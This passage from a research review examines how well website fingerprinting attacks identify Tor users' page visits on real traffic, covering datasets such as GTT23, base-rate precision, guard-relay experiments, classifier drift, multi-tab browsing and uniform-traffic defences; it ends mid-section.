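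A further test, in April 2021, compared training on real traffic with the usual training on synthetic traces. The classifier only had to decide whether a visit was to one of five monitored sites. The researchers measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision across all alarm thresholds. On the most favourable of ten randomly chosen sets of sites, the classifier scored 0.52 when trained on real traffic and 0.03 when trained on synthetic traces. Adding synthetic traces to the real ones made no difference. On another of the ten sets, even training on real traffic gave a score of only 0.02.

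The score of 0.03 is the most damaging result for earlier studies, which had trained and tested their classifiers on traffic from automated browsers. But it comes from one classifier at one relay, and the automated browser had loaded only one address per chosen site, while real users could open any page.

The safety precautions also weakened the attack, since a real attacker could keep an archive of traces and train more powerful classifiers on it. In the test on popular sites, accuracy rose from 30% to 58.5% as the researchers increased the training examples from 25 to 100 per site, but their limited hardware kept them from using more. A determined attacker could probably do better than this careful first attempt.

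### GTT23

*A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) describes GTT23 ("Genuine Tor Traces"), a dataset of real Tor traffic collected in 2023. Researchers have been able to request the data since 2024, and the paper appeared at a network measurement conference in March 2026.

The team ran eight exit relays for 13 weeks. The relays recorded a random fifth of the circuits leading to ordinary internet sites for three weeks and only one in fifty for the other ten, so any particular circuit is unlikely to be in the data. Each record contains the day, the port number, a scrambled version of the site's name, and the time, direction and type of up to 5,000 cells. The researchers scrambled the names with a secret random value and then destroyed that value, so nobody can test guesses about which sites the records belong to. Their institution's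 ethics board and the Tor Research Safety Board reviewed the plan.

GTT23 contains 13.9 million traces from 1.14 million domains. The largest earlier data set in the researchers' comparison has 2.3 million. They surveyed 28 data sets published since 2008 and found the same weaknesses in all of them. The data sets contained only web traffic, mostly from an automated browser loading popular home pages, and the number of visits to each site did not reflect how often people visit it.

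Real traffic looked very different from a series of complete page loads. Half of the traces have 25 cells or fewer, enough for about 10 kilobytes, whereas more than 90% of web pages are larger than 450 kilobytes. Jansen and colleagues suspect that many of the circuits failed early. About 80% of the domains appear only once, and when a domain appears more than once, its traces usually vary enormously in length. Roughly 4% of the circuits did not use a web port. Most of these carried lookups of who owns internet addresses, which an earlier study had linked to automated scans of large networks.

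An attacker would have to avoid false alarms on all this traffic. The shortest traces should be a minor obstacle, because a program could discard them by length alone. The variation within each site is harder to deal with. Someone visiting a news site might read one article or twenty, and GTT23 gives all those visits the same label. The dataset therefore cannot be used to measure how well an attacker would find one particular page.

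### Why the exit and the guard record different traces

Another limitation of data from an exit relay is that the attacker would be watching from the user's end of the circuit. Suppose a cell takes 40 milliseconds to travel between the guard and the exit. Some of the page's data leaves the exit at time 0 and passes the guard at 40. A request from the user passes the guard at 10 and reaches the exit at 50. The exit's operator therefore records the data before the request, and the guard's operator records them in the opposite order. Many classifiers rely entirely on the order of incoming and outgoing cells, so the same page load gives them different inputs at the two relays. Queues at busy relays distort the traces further.

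Cherubin and colleagues measured the effect in a closed world, using page loads from their own browser. They trained a classifier at the exit and tested it at both the exit and the guard. With five sites, accuracy was 91% at the exit and 86% at the guard. With 750 sites, it was 52% at the exit and 34% at the guard.

Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *Repositioning Real-World Website Fingerprinting on Tor*, tried to correct for the difference between exit and guard traces by replaying exit traces through a simulated Tor network and recording what a guard would have observed. *CELLSHIFT* (Jansen, 2026) reports their estimate that training on uncorrected exit traces reduces an attacker's accuracy by 17% in the median case and 93% in the worst. A seminar abstract, the University of Edinburgh's *10 March 2025* (2025), adds that the team trained and tested more than 3,500 classifiers on GTT23.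 In the abstract, Jansen concludes that fingerprinting real users is harder than researchers had thought, and that studies using only synthetic data may broadly overestimate the threat.

Jansen has since found that the 2024 simulation left out most of the control messages Tor uses to open and close connections, which made the simulated traces too short. To measure the error, he recorded the same page loads at both ends of real circuits. The exit traces differed from the real guard traces at 147 positions on average, and the simulated guard traces differed from them at 175, so the simulation had made the exit traces less like the guard's. The 2024 study used simulated traces for both training and testing, which may have hidden some of the error's effect, so its exact estimates are unreliable.

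The 2026 paper introduces a correction, based on the delays within each circuit, that reduced the average difference to 126 positions. Jansen used the correction to produce test traces from GTT23 that resemble what a guard would record, and to produce better training data. The table shows the accuracy of Deep Fingerprinting on two collections of traffic.

| Test traffic | Trained on uncorrected exit traces | Trained on corrected and varied traces |
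|---|---|---|
| 421 pages loaded by an automated browser | 79% | 90% |
| 100 sites visited by real users | 46% | 70% |

Deep Fingerprinting did worse on 100 real sites than on 421 synthetic pages, although choosing among fewer options should be easier. Sirinam and Juarez had measured 98.3% accuracy for it on 95 home pages. The other eight classifiers in Jansen's test on real traffic reached between 16% and 67% accuracy with the better training data. The test conditions still favored the attacker, because users visited only the 100 monitored sites, all of them popular, and Jansen removed traces with fewer than 1,000 cells and supplied 800 training examples per site.

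These figures support the sceptics more firmly than the 2024 estimates do. But better training data alone raised Deep Fingerprinting's accuracy on real traffic by 24 percentage points, so an attacker could probably exceed 70%.

### What the sceptics concede

These researchers all consider website fingerprinting possible. Cherubin and colleagues expect general surveillance to fail once the number of monitored sites passes a threshold somewhere between five and 25, but they accept that an attacker targeting one site and one user's particular set-up may succeed. Shadbeh and colleagues, whose team includes Wang, also dispute the more general claim, and report that fingerprinting remains highly effective against real background traffic at a guard relay.

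Juarez and colleagues similarly distinguish watching one person from watching everyone. An attacker who knows the target's browser version and type of connection can train a classifier under the same conditions, which avoids much of the mismatch that caused the largest losses of accuracy in their experiments. Perry conceded that some pages are easy to tell apart under any conditions, and gave Wikipedia and YouTube as an example.

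In reply to Perry's post, Wang described a case in which the attacker already has other information. A government wants to know who wrote an anonymous blog post, and it has recorded the traffic of 1,000 people who were using Tor when the post appeared. A classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2% would probably flag the author and about two other people. Wang thought one more post would most likely be enough to identify the author.

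Perry conceded that false alarms would be much less of a problem with a known time and a limited group of suspects, but called this "a very narrow case" on which to argue that all defences had failed. It is narrow compared with monitoring everyone on Tor, but may be fairly ordinary for an investigator who already has a list of suspects.

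## Rare visits and false alarms

Perry's concession left the use of fingerprinting for wider surveillance in dispute. Most people under such surveillance never visit a monitored page and the rest seldom do, so most alarms may be false and the observer may be unable to act on them.

### Precision at a realistic ratio

Wang (2020), in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, proposed r-precision, which includes this rarity in the calculation:

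π_r = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR)

- r is the number of unmonitored visits for every monitored one.
- TPR, the true-positive rate, is recall, counting only visits that the classifier assigns to the right page.
- WPR, the wrong-positive rate, is the share of monitored visits that it assigns to the wrong monitored page.
- FPR is the false-positive rate.

If there are r other visits for each monitored visit, the observer can expect TPR correct alarms, WPR alarms that name the wrong page, and r × FPR false alarms per monitored visit. Wrong positives are counted separately from false positives because they come from monitored visits, so they are not multiplied by r.

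The table gives precision for a classifier with a recall of 0.90, ignoring wrong positives.

| False-positive rate | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.2% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Both classifiers look excellent at r = 10. At r = 1,000, the first raises about 80 false alarms for every 9 correct ones, and more than two-thirds of the second's alarms are false. A classifier with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of 0.01% to reach a precision of 0.90 at that ratio.

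Shadbeh and colleagues measured values close to those in the table when they tested Deep Fingerprinting against real background traffic at a guard relay. With recall held at 0.90, increasing the unmonitored training traces from 2,000 to 20,000 cut the false-positive rate from about 0.8% to about 0.2% and raised precision at r = 100 from 0.530 to 0.802. The 0.802 is slightly below the table's 0.82, probably because of rounding and some wrong positives.

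Their main result, a precision of 0.956, is for r = 10. They argue that all good classifiers score nearly perfectly on a balanced test, while at extreme ratios false alarms hide the differences between them. Choosing r = 10 is sensible for comparing classifiers, but it shows little about performance when visits are rare, and they acknowledge that precision falls rapidly at r = 1,000. Their published figures for r = 1 and r = 10 imply a false-positive rate of about 0.34%, which would give a precision of about 0.21 at r = 1,000.

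But an observer who expected such rare visits would set a stricter threshold. When Shadbeh and colleagues ran the classifier at a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, it still recognised more than three-quarters of the visits to most monitored pages. If overall recall were 75%, precision at r = 1,000 would be 0.60.

### Why balanced tests mislead

Many earlier papers calculated precision by counting the correct and false alarms in their own test data. The result depends on how many monitored visits the researchers included, not on how often people make such visits. Test sets often contained similar numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, which would be realistic only if about half of people's visits were to monitored pages.

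To show the effect, Wang loaded 100 very popular pages 200 times each as the monitored set, and the next 80,000 pages in a popularity ranking once each as the background. Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Wang notes that the usual method would have given a precision of 0.995, but with 1,000 background visits for every monitored one (r = 1,000), precision was 0.143.

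Accuracy is even less informative at that ratio: Deep Fingerprinting would score about 99.5%, and a program that never raised an alarm 99.9%.

### Giving up recall for precision

Wang then tried to make existing classifiers more cautious. One method withholds an alarm if other pages match the trace almost as well as the top match. Others withhold it if the trace is too unlike known examples of the page, or if several classifiers disagree. Juarez and colleagues had tried a similar check in 2014 and removed more than 63% of false alarms, but concluded that this did not solve the problem.

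The table shows the first method's results. The ≥ sign marks a cautious lower limit, which Wang used when there were too few false alarms for a reliable estimate.

| Classifier | r = 20, original | r = 1,000, original | r = 1,000, more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-fingerprinting | 0.53 | 0.024 | ≥ 0.86 |
| k-NN | 0.615 | 0.032 | ≥ 0.40 |
| CUMUL | 0.701 | 0.047 | 0.076 |

The cautious version of k-fingerprinting raised no false alarms on the 80,000 background pages, but its recall fell from about 0.9 to about 0.4. Wang considers this a good trade for an observer. A whistleblower may decide not to open a page at all if each visit carries even a 10% chance of detection, and someone who returns to a page gives the observer several chances to detect them.

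Precision stayed above 0.81 when Wang monitored 100 randomly chosen pages from the top 100,000 instead of the most popular ones, but it fell sharply when the monitored and unmonitored pages came from the same site. Wang monitored 100 Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics against 10,000 other Wikipedia pages. With recall reduced to 0.2, the cautious classifier reached a precision of only 0.28 at r = 20 and 0.008 at r = 1,000. The articles were small and similar to one another, so their traffic contained less information for distinguishing them. High precision against the front pages of unrelated sites therefore does not mean that an observer could tell which article someone is reading.

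### What a test without errors can prove

A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The table applies this bound to a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and no false alarms in its test, again ignoring wrong positives.

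| Unmonitored visits in the test | Highest plausible false-positive rate | Lowest plausible precision at r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.60 |
| 80,000 | 0.004% | 0.96 |

Several early open-world tests used 5,000 unmonitored pages or fewer. Even a perfect score on such a test could not have shown that a classifier would work at r = 1,000.

Wang's figure of 0.86 combines the lower recall with a slightly stricter bound, the Wilson interval. The true precision could be higher. At r = 10,000, which researchers have also used to project results for AI conversations, a recall of 0.38 and no errors in 80,000 trials would show only that precision is at least about 0.50. Wang attributes the drop in precision at that ratio to the size of the experiment, not to any known weakness of the classifier.

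The bound also assumes that the test visits are a random sample of the traffic the observer will face. Wang's background traffic was one visit to each of 80,000 popular pages, which is not how people browse. The result also came from the best of several settings Wang tried, so luck may partly explain the lack of errors.

Perry had argued that false alarms would also become more common as the number of pages on the web grew. Wang replies that earlier studies unintentionally raised r by adding unmonitored pages to their tests without adding monitored visits. With r fixed at 20, the precision of the cautious k-NN classifier rose from 0.28 to 0.93 as the background grew from 100 pages to 80,000, because the classifier had more examples to learn from. The increase in r may explain why precision fell in the earlier studies, but not why Panchenko and colleagues' classifiers also missed more visits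 to their target pages, since recall does not depend on r.

### How rare are the visits?

Few researchers have measured r for real people. Wang asked four acquaintances to run a program that counted visits in their browser histories, which each contained between 13,161 and 127,095 page visits. With each site counted at most once per browsing session, r was between 14 and 33 for the 100 most popular sites. For 100 sites that at least one of several countries had banned, mostly file-sharing and streaming services, the four people's values were 274, 1,896, 2,534 and 54,338, the last of which is based on a single visit.

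Four people using ordinary browsers cannot represent Tor users, but they visited popular sites far more often than sensitive ones. The sensitive sites were also the most popular of the banned sites. Juarez and colleagues thought a government would be more interested in pages such as an entry in a whistleblower's blog, which people would visit even less often.

In their calculations, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on which pages the observer monitors. They assume a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. If the observer monitored the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, which made up 3.5% of visits in the browsing records they used, about 53% of alarms would be correct. If people visited 30,000 pages equally often and the observer monitored four of them, only 0.4% would be correct.

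Traffic at a Tor exit relay shows the same concentration on a few popular sites. Cherubin and colleagues counted 114,112 sites in one day, and users visited 80% of them only once. When they tested their classifier on sites visited at natural frequencies, average precision was above 0.5 for sets of popular sites but never much above 0.1 for sets drawn from all levels of popularity. Rarity only partly explains the lower precision, because the classifier also had fewer examples of the less popular sites.

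### Watching everyone or a few suspects

In the post on the Tor Project's blog, Perry calculated what would happen if an observer suspected everyone who set off an alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm in N independent page loads is 1 − (1 − FPR)^N. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the observer would wrongly suspect 18% of users after 100 page loads each, and 86.5% after 1,000.

Wang answered in the comments that a sensible observer would rank users by the strength of the evidence rather than treat a single alarm as proof. Perry had also written that false-positive rates generally need to be far below one in a million. Wang objected that such low rates would be necessary only if visits to monitored pages were about that rare.

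Wang's later classifier greatly reduces the problem but might not eliminate it. It made no errors in 80,000 trials, but its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.004%. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 4% of innocent users would set off at least one false alarm in 1,000 page loads, or nearly 40,000 people in a population of a million.

An alarm is much more likely to be correct when the list of suspects is short. In Wang's example of the anonymous blog post with 1,000 possible authors, anyone the classifier flagged would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being the author. If it flagged the same person again when the next post appeared, the probability would rise above 99%, provided the errors were independent.

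Perry doubted that errors would be independent, because a classifier that confuses two similar pages does so on every visit. If an innocent person who set off the first alarm has a 50% chance of setting off the second, the probability that someone flagged twice is the author falls from above 99% to about 47%.

The same objection weakens Perry's own calculation, which also assumed independent errors. If a few similar pages cause most of the false alarms, an attacker will flag fewer innocent people than the formula predicts, but will flag them repeatedly, and they will be harder to clear.

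In 2020 Wang simulated an observer who watches 1,000 page loads per person and looks for habitual visitors to the monitored pages. The cautious classifier identified 63% of people who made two monitored visits and 99% of those who made ten, and it wrongly identified nobody. The original k-fingerprinting classifier wrongly identified between 25% and 43% of innocent people, depending on how rare the visits were. But Wang loaded each background page only once, so the data could not show whether particular pages would repeatedly cause false alarms.

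An observer might also be able to check an alarm against other evidence. Pulls and Dahlberg (2020), in *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles*, consider an observer who can find out whether anyone on Tor visited a monitored site at a given time, for example from the site's access logs. If nobody did, the alarm must be false. When the monitored site is little known, this check would clear most people who repeatedly open a similar page, because another Tor user would seldom visit the site at the same moment.

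In Pulls and Dahlberg's simulations, the check reduced false alarms to about one per million page loads for sites ranked around 10,000th in popularity, and to fewer for less popular sites. At that rate, a classifier with 90% recall would have a precision of 0.90 even at r = 100,000. They therefore think researchers should judge defences by how far they reduce recall, whereas Wang prioritises precision. The check does little to reduce false alarms for the most popular sites, because someone on Tor is nearly always visiting them. It also can't confirm a visit to a particular page, only to the site.

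## Tests against genuine Tor traffic

The precision figures so far assume a classifier's recall and false-positive rate, and researchers have measured most of those rates in the laboratory. They disagree about whether a classifier could match them on real traffic. The 2022 exit-relay study by Cherubin and colleagues suggested that the attack works for about five sites but not for many more. In March 2026, Shadbeh and colleagues reported much better results for the attacker, using traffic from a guard relay.

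### A guard relay with real users in the background

Shadbeh and colleagues ran a guard relay in Canada for more than a year before collecting data, so that Tor users' software would choose it regularly. Their computers in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom loaded 103 pages in Tor Browser, at least 200 times each. Other Tor users' traffic through the relay provided the unmonitored visits.

The researchers recorded the direction and time of each cell, along with temporary connection and circuit numbers. They never saved a user's address or tried to work out which pages anyone visited. They didn't need to, because they could assume that real users were not visiting the monitored pages. To make that assumption safe, they chose pages from sites ranked just outside the 10,000 most popular, and estimated that at most one random visit in 10,000 would be to a monitored page. Any such visit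 would count as a false alarm, making the attack look slightly worse than it was.

| | Usual laboratory test | 2022 exit-relay study | 2026 guard-relay study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored visits | Automated | Real in training, real or automated in testing | Automated |
| Other visits | Automated | Real | Real |
| Training traffic recorded at | The user's computer | An exit relay | A guard relay |
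| Test traffic recorded at | The user's computer | An exit relay, or a guard relay for automated visits | A guard relay |
| Each label names | A page | A site | A page |

The collection contains more than 800,000 traces, of which about 112,000 came from real users. Most of the rest belong to a later experiment on Conflux, a system that splits a Tor user's traffic between two circuits. The main results come from about 42,000 automated visits and a pool of just under 80,000 real traces, all from before Conflux.

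### When the attacker trains on a different network

An attacker rarely has the same internet connection as the victim. Shadbeh and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on visits from Australia and tested them on visits from Canada. A round trip to the guard took about 223 milliseconds from the Australian computer and 68 from the Canadian one. The unmonitored traffic in the test data was also a month newer than that in the training data.

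The table gives F1 scores with ten unmonitored visits for every monitored one, a base rate of about 9%. The laboratory column uses the traces from the original Deep Fingerprinting study.

| Classifier | Laboratory traces | Trained in Australia, tested in Canada | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.921 | 0.872 | 0.964 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.825 | 0.430 | 0.942 |
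| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.964 | 0.046 | 0.974 |
| Holmes | 0.950 | 0.009 | 0.953 |

Deep Fingerprinting did almost as well across networks as in the laboratory, with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922. The two newest classifiers, Robust Fingerprinting and Holmes, had the best laboratory scores but found almost nothing when the network changed. The researchers set each classifier's alarm threshold to the value that gave the best F1 score. A real attacker would have to choose the threshold without knowing the right answers.

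Shadbeh and colleagues blame the collapse on timing. Deep Fingerprinting does not use it, whereas Robust Fingerprinting's time slots are by default only about 44 milliseconds long. On the hypothetical page with a small map, the browser has to receive one batch of files before it can request the next. Each wait includes a trip from the guard to the user and back, which takes about 155 milliseconds longer for the Australian computer. By the third batch, the same cells pass the guard about 310 milliseconds later, or seven slots further along, although their order may be unchanged.

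To check this, the researchers trained the classifiers on both networks and added random delays of up to 20 milliseconds between the cells of the monitored test visits. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, recall fell from about 0.98 to 0.31 for Robust Fingerprinting and from 0.96 to 0.79 for Holmes, but by only 0.03 for Deep Fingerprinting. The test was severe because delays of that size would add about 50 seconds to a trace of 5,000 cells.

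Misaligned time slots probably don't fully explain Robust Fingerprinting's low recall. Lengthening the slots to 300 milliseconds, about twice the difference in delay between the networks, raised its recall only from about 0.01 to 0.19. Deep Fingerprinting's recall was about 0.94 under similar conditions. The two connections may also have differed in bandwidth.

An attacker can avoid much of the problem by training on several networks. With both countries in the training data, every classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.94. But the random delays lowered Robust Fingerprinting's performance even after this broader training, so it might still fail against a victim on an unfamiliar kind of connection.

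Deep Fingerprinting also needed fairly little training data. With 70 visits per page, its recall was 0.90, and 200 visits raised it only to 0.94. Nearly half the pages reached 75% recall with fewer than 20 training visits, while six never reached it.

An internet provider can't sort cells by circuit, but it might still identify sites nearly as well as a guard operator. Without circuit numbers, Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score across networks fell only from 0.939 to 0.920. But the researchers used start and end times from their own browser to isolate each monitored visit, whereas a provider would have to find those boundaries in the traffic.

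Identifying a page early enough to block it looks much harder. In Deng and colleagues' 2025 laboratory comparison of eleven classifiers, Holmes had an F1 score of 0.90 after 40% of the loading time. But in the guard-relay study, where the network changed between training and testing, Holmes recognised almost nothing at any stage, and Deep Fingerprinting needed 90% of the trace to reach a recall of about 0.8.

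### Other networks, browsers and proxies

Studies of encrypted traffic outside Tor also find that classifiers perform worse when the network changes, though by varying amounts. In *One Task to Rule Them All*, Akbari, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on plenty of labelled traffic from one network and tested them on another, designing the test to exclude changes over time. The best classifiers scored between 30% and 40%, not much better than a simple method that copies the label of the most similar training example.

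*ResAware* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses for attacks trained on visits to 100 sites from one location and tested on visits from five others. Deep Fingerprinting had an average F1 score of 0.85 and Robust Fingerprinting 0.76.

Changing the browser lowered scores far more in the same study. When Fan and colleagues trained on Chrome and tested on Edge and Firefox, the two classifiers scored 0.04 and 0.18. This is less of a problem for an attacker targeting Tor users, since most of them use Tor Browser. The uniformity that protects them from browser fingerprinting therefore makes website fingerprinting easier.

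People who use proxies to get around censorship create a similar difficulty when they switch protocols. *Mitigating Proxy-Induced Traffic Drift in Website Fingerprinting via Model-Agnostic Traffic Tailoring* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that each protocol adds its own messages and extra bytes, which cause errors in a classifier that wasn't trained on them. Removing packets that match these additions raised F1 scores by an average of 0.12, or roughly 27%, which implies that the average rose from about 0.44 to 0.56.

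### How quickly training data ages

Even on an unchanged network, a classifier loses accuracy as pages change and stop producing the traffic it learned to associate with them. Researchers call this change in traffic concept drift. Cui and colleagues define it formally as a change over time in p(X, y), the joint distribution of traces X and their labels y.

Shadbeh and colleagues used their British computer to measure drift. They trained each classifier once and tested it on fresh traffic two and six months later, again with ten unmonitored visits for each monitored one. The table gives F1 scores.

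| Classifier | At the start | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.967 | 0.854 | 0.685 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.956 | 0.827 | 0.653 |
| k-fingerprinting | 0.926 | 0.761 | 0.547 |
| Robust Fingerprinting | 0.972 | 0.907 | 0.754 |
| Holmes | 0.966 | 0.740 | 0.622 |

Robust Fingerprinting, which had failed when the network changed, held up best over time. Most of its decline came from missed visits. Recall fell from 0.955 to 0.673, while precision fell from 0.989 to 0.857. Only when monitored visits are common does this support the conclusion of Shadbeh and colleagues that its alarms stayed mostly reliable. Its false-positive rate rose from almost zero to about 0.8%. At that rate, with 1,000 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, precision would be about 0.08 unless the attacker set a stricter threshold.

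Deng and colleagues followed 102 sites on Tor for longer, from March 2024 to July 2025. They trained eleven classifiers on traffic from the first day and tested them on later traffic, up to 480 days on. Robust Fingerprinting was again the most durable, with 69% accuracy against 52% for Deep Fingerprinting. Retraining with ten new examples per site brought Robust Fingerprinting to 81% on day 270 and 70% on day 480, compared with 59% and 43% for Deep Fingerprinting. Triplet Fingerprinting, which was designed for retraining with few examples, did no better.

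The ranking of the two attacks reversed in Fan and colleagues' data from outside Tor. Between 30 and 150 days after training, Robust Fingerprinting's F1 score dropped from 0.90 to 0.37, and Deep Fingerprinting's from 0.91 to 0.61. An attacker therefore can't rely on one design to stay accurate over time on every kind of traffic.

*More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) traces such failures to two causes that compound each other. A page does not load the same set of files on every visit, and network protocols may pack the same files into packets differently. Fan and colleagues found that the files change more slowly than the packets. A passive observer can't identify the files in a victim's encrypted traffic, but can list them when loading the pages for training. They used those lists to train one classifier, then used its output to help train a second that received only the traffic.

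This raised the F1 score of Var-CNN, the best of the ordinary classifiers, from 0.73 to 0.81 after 150 days. The benefit was smaller in an open world with 100 unmonitored visits for each monitored one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose from 22% to 27%, and precision at the higher recall would be about 21%.

Deng and colleagues (not the team that compared eleven classifiers) report that their program, SCSM, beat the best competing method by an average of 6.0% when the guard's location, the pages' content or the browser changed.

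An attacker with a short list of pages may do better to load them again. Seventy visits to each of 103 pages is 7,210 page loads. If each took at most 45 seconds, the time limit in the guard-relay study, one computer could finish in about four days. Drift is a much bigger obstacle for monitoring many thousands of pages.

### Why the exit-relay study found so much less

Shadbeh and colleagues suggest three reasons why Cherubin and colleagues had so much less success. The earlier study trained at an exit relay and tested at a guard, it labelled traces by site instead of by page, and in its final experiment some sites had as few as ten training examples.

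They doubt that the change of relay was the main problem, because Jansen and colleagues tried to correct for it in 2024 and still found a median F1 score of only 0.35. But Jansen's *CELLSHIFT* found that the 2024 simulation had made exit traces less like guard traces, so that score doesn't rule out the change of relay as the main problem.

A shortage of training data is probably not the main reason classifiers do poorly on genuine Tor traffic. Deng and colleagues tested their eleven classifiers on GTT23, the collection of real traces from exit relays. The classifiers had about 100 training examples for each of 100 monitored sites, while Deep Fingerprinting had done well at the guard with 70 per site. The training and test traces also came from the same kind of relay. Yet the best precision was only 0.50 with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits, and 0.36 with five unmonitored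 visits for each monitored one.

The most likely remaining explanations are that GTT23 labels traffic by site rather than by page, and that real users may open any number of a site's pages or stop a page halfway through loading. Without page labels, the dataset can't be used to tell which problem matters more.

The guard-relay study avoided both problems by using automated visits to known pages. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that such visits are realistic enough. Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes and gives everyone similar settings, and sites that adapt to a visitor's location use the exit relay's instead. They add that many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, rarely change. In their view, if an attacker can recognise clean page loads, Tor already needs stronger defences.

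This is good evidence that some visits are exposed. But the recall of 0.922 applies only to complete, undisturbed loads of the exact pages the attacker trained on. Shadbeh and colleagues acknowledge that real visits might be harder to recognise and say this should be tested next. Jansen and colleagues had already argued that real traces matter even more for testing a classifier than for training it.

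The false-positive rate is also uncertain because every monitored visit came from an automated browser and every other visit from a real user. A classifier could therefore avoid false alarms partly by learning what automated visits look like. Shadbeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by trimming the beginning and end of each trace, limiting its duration, and avoiding a common automation tool that web servers are known to treat differently.

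The high recall shows that Deep Fingerprinting could tell the monitored pages apart, because a visit counted only if the classifier named the right page. But the data set has no automated visits to unmonitored pages, which would have shown whether the classifier was also using this shortcut.

The researchers kept only about 1% of the circuits that passed through the relay before Conflux. Most of the discarded circuits had fewer than 200 cells, while the smallest monitored page produced about 300, so an attacker could discard them too. Keeping these easy cases might even have lowered the false-positive rate. The filter is more of a problem for recall, because an attacker using it may discard a visit to a monitored page if the user closes the page early, and the published figure doesn't count such losses.

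The ratio of ten unmonitored visits to one monitored visit also favors the attack. The relay handled about 1.3 million user circuits a day, and 1% of that is 13,000. If 13 of those were visits to monitored pages, Deep Fingerprinting would find 12 of them and raise about 44 false alarms, at the rates in the main test. A match would be poor evidence against any one user, but the attack would narrow 13,000 page loads to about 56 for closer investigation.

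### Several tabs at once

Juarez and colleagues showed in 2014 that a second page loading at the same time could ruin a classifier's accuracy. Researchers have since designed classifiers for mixed traffic, but many of them work only if the number of open tabs is known. *Towards Robust Multi-tab Website Fingerprinting* (2025) introduces ARES, which removes this requirement by training a separate classifier for each site. Each classifier detects only whether its own site is present, so ARES can identify any number of sites in the same trace.

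Deng and colleagues tested ARES and ten other classifiers on sessions with two to five tabs, in a closed world of 100 sites. They used a version of average precision that is higher when a classifier ranks the open sites above the others. ARES scored 0.78, Var-CNN 0.57 and Deep Fingerprinting 0.46. Robust Fingerprinting scored lowest, at 0.03, although it was the most durable of the eleven over time.

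After 20% of a page's loading time, ARES had an F1 score of only 0.03, compared with 0.53 for Holmes. Deng and colleagues concluded that no classifier performs well under all the conditions they tested, and real users' traffic may involve several of those conditions at once.

A guard operator can often avoid the problem by sorting cells by circuit. But Tor Browser separates traffic by site, not by tab, so three articles from the same newspaper open in three tabs normally share a circuit. The guard operator then has to work out which traffic belongs to which article, just as an internet provider would.

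### Several pages from one site

Reading several pages on a site also gives the observer more evidence about which site it is. Mitseva and Panchenko (2024), in *Stop, Don’t Click Here Anymore*, measured how much this helps, using 90 inner pages from each of 100 popular sites.

The tests began with single pages. Deep Fingerprinting was 93% accurate on pages it had trained on. When it had trained on one page per site and had to recognise a different page from the same site, accuracy fell to 44%. Training on many pages of each site, with the same total number of traces, raised this to 71%. The good results at the guard relay therefore show that an attacker can find chosen pages, but not that the attacker would notice someone reading other pages on the same site.

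Mitseva and Panchenko then combined the evidence from several pages. For each page x, an ordinary classifier estimates the probability p(s | x) that it belongs to site s. Their most effective method for most classifiers multiplies these estimates:

score(s) = p(s | x₁) × p(s | x₂) × … × p(s | x_m)

Suppose the first page gives site A a probability of 0.5 and site B 0.4, and the second page gives them 0.6 and 0.1. The first page only slightly favours A, but multiplying the probabilities across both pages gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.04.

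Given traffic from two pages of a site, Deep Fingerprinting identified the site nearly 90% of the time. With three pages, it did so about 95% of the time. It had not trained on any of those pages. Mitseva and Panchenko also modelled the order in which people follow links, but this did not improve on their best method, so an observer doesn't need to predict a visitor's route through a site.

In an open world with 5,000 background sites, classifiers that used three pages from a site reached a perfect F1 score on about 60% of the monitored sites. Using more pages raised the share to almost 75%, while classifiers that used a single page reached a perfect score on hardly any site. But the background contained only nine pages per site, which makes at most 5,000 separate nine-page visits. Even with perfect recall and no false alarms, a test of that size could show only that precision is at least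 about 0.6 when one visit in a thousand is to a monitored site.

Even when four of the nine pages came from other sites, multiplying the classifier's probabilities for each page identified the main site 81% of the time. Averaging the probabilities, with more weight on its most confident predictions, raised this to 97%.

All of this assumes that the user keeps to one tab and the observer knows where each page load begins and ends. A guard operator would know this in part, because pages from the same site usually share a circuit, but would still have to find the boundaries between those pages. GTT23 contains real circuits of this kind, with no page boundaries marked, and the best precision on it was 0.50 even when half the visits were to monitored sites. Mitseva and Panchenko's gains come from automated visits that they had already divided into pages, whereas an attacker would first have to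 divide real traffic.

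## Defences that make traffic uniform

Even the sceptics accept that an attacker can recognise some page loads on Tor. Some researchers argue that a defence is worth having only if it provably limits how well any attack can do. In *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2014) argue that earlier defences failed because researchers had tested them only against specific attacks. They also distrust random noise, because an attacker who can link several page loads may be able to remove part of it.

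Later results mostly support them. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) lists the strongest published closed-world attack on each of eight defences. Attackers reached 67% to 97% accuracy against the four that had no proven limit or anything close to one, and 25% against Tamaraw, the best-known design with a proven limit.

### Why identical traces defeat every classifier

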